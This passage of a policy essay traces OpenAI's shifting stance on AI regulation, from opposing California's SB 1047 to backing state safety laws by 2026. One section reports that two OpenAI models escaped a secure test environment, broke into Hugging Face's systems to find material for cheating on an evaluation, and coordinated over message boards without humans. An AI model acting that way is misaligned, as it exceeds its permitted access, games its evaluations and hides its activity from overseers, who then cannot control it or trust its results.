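A few weeks later, on September 28, OpenAI said it had chosen not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", the company said in a statement quoted by Parks (2026) in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, meaning OpenAI did not trust it enough to stick to what it had permission to do. A bad result can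 therefore stop a release when OpenAI is the judge. It is still unknown what would happen if government testers wanted to stop a release and OpenAI disagreed.

### The September 2026 accord

The next day Brockman signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the name given in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) also signed. The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" on their models, hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

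Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signatories agreed that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before.

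An audit of controls could catch problems that a test of one model would miss. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the hacking incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That incident set off the latest push for safety measures. An auditor with access to staff and internal messages might find such a failure. But under the accord, the company hires the auditor, and no regulator is due to receive the report.

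The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House announced a timetable. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

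### The case for voluntary access, and the freedom to leave

OpenAI argues for voluntary access partly because government testers have national security knowledge that a company lacks, including classified information about what attackers can do and want to do. It also argues that informal cooperation is fast, as the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent showed, and that continuing work with testers can go deeper than a single evaluation before launch.

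The NSA does have the expertise, but that is a weak argument for a voluntary system, because the agency would know just as much if the test were compulsory. Speed and openness depend more on goodwill. A company that sees the tester as a partner may hand over prototypes and its monitors' private reasoning, while one that fears a veto may give only what the law requires. This is plausible, but the United States has not tried compulsory testing of frontier models, so nobody knows how much it would reduce cooperation.

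A company can leave a testing agreement, and it has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result. It could also weaken the testing while formally staying in, by offering a shorter testing period or an earlier version of the model, or by deciding that a particular release is not "major". The institutes' complaints about limited time and an unfinished version of o1 show how much these terms matter, even when nobody is acting in bad faith.

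Some lawyers doubt that participation is really voluntary. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, taking part in the 2026 review may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) likewise asks whether the government might use early access to impose "soft mandates". This pressure may keep OpenAI in the program, but it depends on who holds office and how much they care about testing, and a company cannot check in advance what officials will demand. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations would replace this informal pressure with a legal requirement to take part.

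## What OpenAI did when states wrote their own rules

### Opposition to SB 1047

By August 2024 California's legislature was close to passing a bill that contained several measures Altman had recommended to the US Senate fifteen months earlier. SB 1047, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to assess before release whether such a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. They had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and they could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 an independent auditor would check their compliance every year.

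Under SB 1047, the developer would run the tests and judge the results itself, and it would not need a license. But the state attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules, and a court could order the developer to stop. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations.

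Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Kwon supported the aim of safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security and federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He argued that states would weaken everyone's work if they competed for the few available experts, and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. He thought states should deal with problems such as deepfakes and biased hiring software.

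Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He said the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". That is nearly right. Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules, but he did not argue that the tests were unworkable or the audits too expensive. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue but doubted that it would, and pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for a federal one. He dismissed the warning about companies leaving, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its offices.

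Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), two former OpenAI employees who had resigned over safety, were harsher in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that the federal efforts Kwon cited would do nothing to stop a company from releasing a foreseeably catastrophic product. They also argued that SB 1047 mostly required what OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily. That argument understates how much the bill added, since the White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalties. They made a more telling comparison with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes to the bill and then concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance. Anthropic faced the same Chinese competitors and the same prospect of differing state laws as OpenAI, so those pressures alone did not force a frontier developer to oppose the bill.

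The legislature passed SB 1047 a week after Kwon's letter. About 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta then issued a statement supporting it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, as OpenAI had wanted, but not for the company's main reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He rejected the principle behind OpenAI's letter, disagreeing with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. A California-only approach "may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress did not act. He soon convened a group of experts to advise on what to do next.

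### The August 2025 letter to Newsom

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on that group's recommendations. It had already passed the state senate 37–0 when OpenAI's Christopher Lehane wrote to the governor on August 11, 2025. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, proposed a way for OpenAI to satisfy whatever rules California adopted, but he did not mention SB 53.

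Under his proposal, the state would consider a frontier developer compliant with its requirements if the developer signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that helps developers show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. A "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency such as CAISI would also be enough. OpenAI already had a CAISI agreement and had just announced that it would sign the EU code, so on a plain reading it would have had to do nothing more to comply with California's rules. OpenAI had asked the federal government for a similar exemption that March.

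Lehane gave four main reasons:

- California's rules would duplicate, or conflict with, those of the EU and the federal government.
- National bodies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because they had access to sensitive information and security expertise.
- Small developers could not bear the compliance costs that large ones could.
- Burdening American developers with inconsistent state rules would help their Chinese rivals, much as he had argued in March.

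### How far the letter answered SB 53

An analysis from July 16, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), shows what the bill involved shortly before Lehane wrote, including amendments the committee was proposing. A large developer would have to:

- publish a safety protocol explaining how it tested for catastrophic risks and reduced them
- publish the results of its risk assessments with each new model and, if release would pose a catastrophic risk, its reasons for going ahead
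- report critical safety incidents to the attorney general within 15 days, and tell law enforcement about imminent threats within 24 hours
- allow employees to report dangers to the authorities without retaliation
- from 2030, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following its own protocol

None of these duties required California to test a model. Lehane was right that CAISI could do work that the state could not, but SB 53 did not require the state to do that work. The duplication argument has the same problem, because CAISI tested models, while SB 53 dealt mainly with what a company told the public and the state, and with what its employees could safely disclose. If anything, the two arrangements complemented each other, since a developer could cooperate fully with CAISI and still publish no safety protocol.

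The EU code overlapped with SB 53 much more, so the duplication argument is stronger there. But critics of Lehane's letter pointed out that SB 53 required developers to publish certain safety documents outright, while the code required publication only where it was necessary for particular purposes. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a Substack post (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), distinguishes harmonization, in which governments align their definitions and paperwork but each keeps its power to enforce, from substitution, in which one set of rules replaces another. Lehane was asking for substitution, although he used the word "harmonizing".

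Critics also objected that a company could sign the EU code, break it, and apparently still count as compliant in California. The EU might choose not to act, and California would have no power to enforce the code. A company might also follow the code for the models it sold in Europe and offer Californians something else. OpenAI (2025) published a summary of the letter the next day that referred to companies "adhering" to federal and global guidelines, which sounds stricter, but the specific recommendation was still to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed.

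The CAISI option was weaker still, because the agreement was voluntary and Lehane did not say whether a developer that left it would lose its exemption. By critics' count, CAISI had only about 12 technical staff, and a federal hiring freeze made it hard to recruit more. CAISI had found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but a team that small would struggle to test every important model regularly, and California would have relied on it to cover any developer that chose this option. The state could have fixed some of these problems by attaching conditions, such as continued testing and public results, but Lehane proposed none.

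His concern for small firms was reasonable, but the committee's amendments largely addressed it by limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, on top of the 10²⁶ threshold for computing power. Deemed compliance would have mostly helped large companies, since they were the ones signing agreements with CAISI. The argument about China depends on how much SB 53 would have slowed American developers. Publishing documents and reporting incidents would have taken some work, but the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

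### SB 53 becomes law

On August 29, after Lehane's letter, another Assembly committee weakened the bill by removing the outside audits and raising the revenue threshold to $500 million, according to nomadsvagabonds. OpenAI's part in this is disputed. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that sponsored the bill, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill's requirements. Calvin was not neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Still, the letter shows that OpenAI wanted a way to avoid the state's requirements.

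Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify which tests to run or what results are acceptable, and it gives no official the power to block a release.

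The law requires a developer to follow its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so breaking a promise that OpenAI once made voluntarily can now have legal consequences. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the fine is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

Some reporting duties had shrunk since July. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from using models internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorized access to a model's weights now counted as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury.

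The law recognizes federal standards, but much more narrowly than Lehane had proposed. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and the state will deem it compliant to the extent that it does. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law. This addresses the objection that signing is not the same as complying, and it could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that chose to rely on it.

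The clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and protect whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the clause more broadly, as a safe harbor based on federal rules similar to the standards in SB 53. A CAISI testing agreement would not qualify under the clause, since it is not a law, regulation or guidance document.

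In his signing statement, Newsom defended California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. He had taken much the same view when he vetoed SB 1047.

### Reverse federalism

By spring 2026 OpenAI was promoting state laws. Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism" in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. Because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would encourage large states to pass matching laws that together amounted to a national standard. Lehane said California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose.

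New York's RAISE Act, passed in late 2025, imposed transparency and reporting requirements similar to California's. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had weakened the act by pressing Governor Kathy Hochul to bring it closer to SB 53. Lehane said the company had been particularly successful in shaping both states' laws through their governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any single stakeholder had engineered his decisions. Both OpenAI and Calvin had reasons to exaggerate the company's influence, but they agreed that it had tried to make the two laws alike.

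Under reverse federalism, as in the 2025 letter, OpenAI wanted to follow one set of rules, but it now accepted that states could write them. Lehane took the idea from the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates saw as giveaways to the companies. A uniform standard may well be weak, and the state AI laws that OpenAI favored mostly avoided large penalties and new liability for catastrophic harm.

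OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which added mandatory third-party audits to the requirements in California and New York. This fits that pattern less well, because if OpenAI had wanted only uniform and undemanding rules, it could have asked Illinois to copy the other two states. Calvin had expected it to do that. He told Politico he was pleasantly surprised, and that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset" after a period in which OpenAI had seemed "extremely reactive and haphazard". Calvin had fought the company over SB 53, so his praise is fairly good evidence of a real change.

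### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later disclosed that the models had used message boards to work together without human involvement, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

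On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. SB 53 was poorly suited to an incident like the one at Hugging Face because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Without a death or injury, an incident must involve catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

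The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also wanted an agreement across the AI industry. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, called on AI companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up, with outsiders verifying that they did so.

On September 9 OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of them and had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". Two of the bills deal directly with testing AI models. SB 813 would create a process to designate qualified, independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence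 requirements for AI auditors. In 2023 OpenAI had hesitated over outside assessments partly because it was unclear who should carry them out. The two bills addressed that concern, though Lehane still preferred that Congress set the requirements for assessors.

The other two were AB 1864, on safety screening by companies that make synthetic DNA, and SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots. OpenAI had already supported the chatbot bill in an August 28 letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Newsom signed two of the four bills that month, according to Stanciuc.

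In the September post, Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". That fairly describes the company's position in 2026, but not in August 2025, when he asked the governor for a way around the state's requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill.

### Weighing the explanations

OpenAI's explanation that AI had become more capable fits its September endorsements well. Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber level only weeks before, which was a good reason to reconsider if OpenAI believed its own test results. But OpenAI had backed audits in Illinois that spring, before Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face, so neither event can explain why it began supporting state laws.

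The break-in best explains the August request, because OpenAI asked for rules on almost exactly what had gone wrong. The company may have learned from the break-in, wanted to repair its reputation, or both. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the request might help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that tougher rules could also create a "moat" around established companies. Monitoring during development takes staff and computing power, which smaller rivals may not be able to afford. OpenAI had made a similar point the year before, when it wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

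The rules could plausibly protect OpenAI from new competitors, but probably only to a limited extent under the law as it stands. Most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Lehane wanted federal frontier rules to exempt startups too. SB 53's incident-reporting rules, however, cover any developer that trains a model above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. If California wrote the monitoring requirement just as broadly, it could burden a new company trying to catch up. Kimura thought the rules might be both an advantage for OpenAI and a necessary protection.

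Reverse federalism explains the start of the change better than the other accounts. Once California and New York had passed laws, OpenAI could no longer avoid state regulation by opposing it, and had more to gain from making the laws consistent. But reverse federalism does not explain why, by August 2026, OpenAI was also seeking stricter rules and had asked California to go further than the other states.

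### Brockman's super PAC

Some of OpenAI's critics also point to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they operate independently of candidates. The network campaigns against state AI rules with money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Politico reported that it spent well over $1 million trying to defeat the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for the US House.

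As Stanciuc pointed out, the money is Brockman's own, so the group's spending is not evidence of company policy. OpenAI was openly backing state bills while the group campaigned against state rules. Stanciuc suggested that the two positions are compatible if the concern is which state rules pass, not whether states regulate at all. That may be true of Brockman, but it is a guess about his motives. The spending could still affect how legislators deal with OpenAI, because a state lawmaker considering a stricter bill than the company wants knows that its president has helped pay for a campaign against a legislator who wrote another bill.
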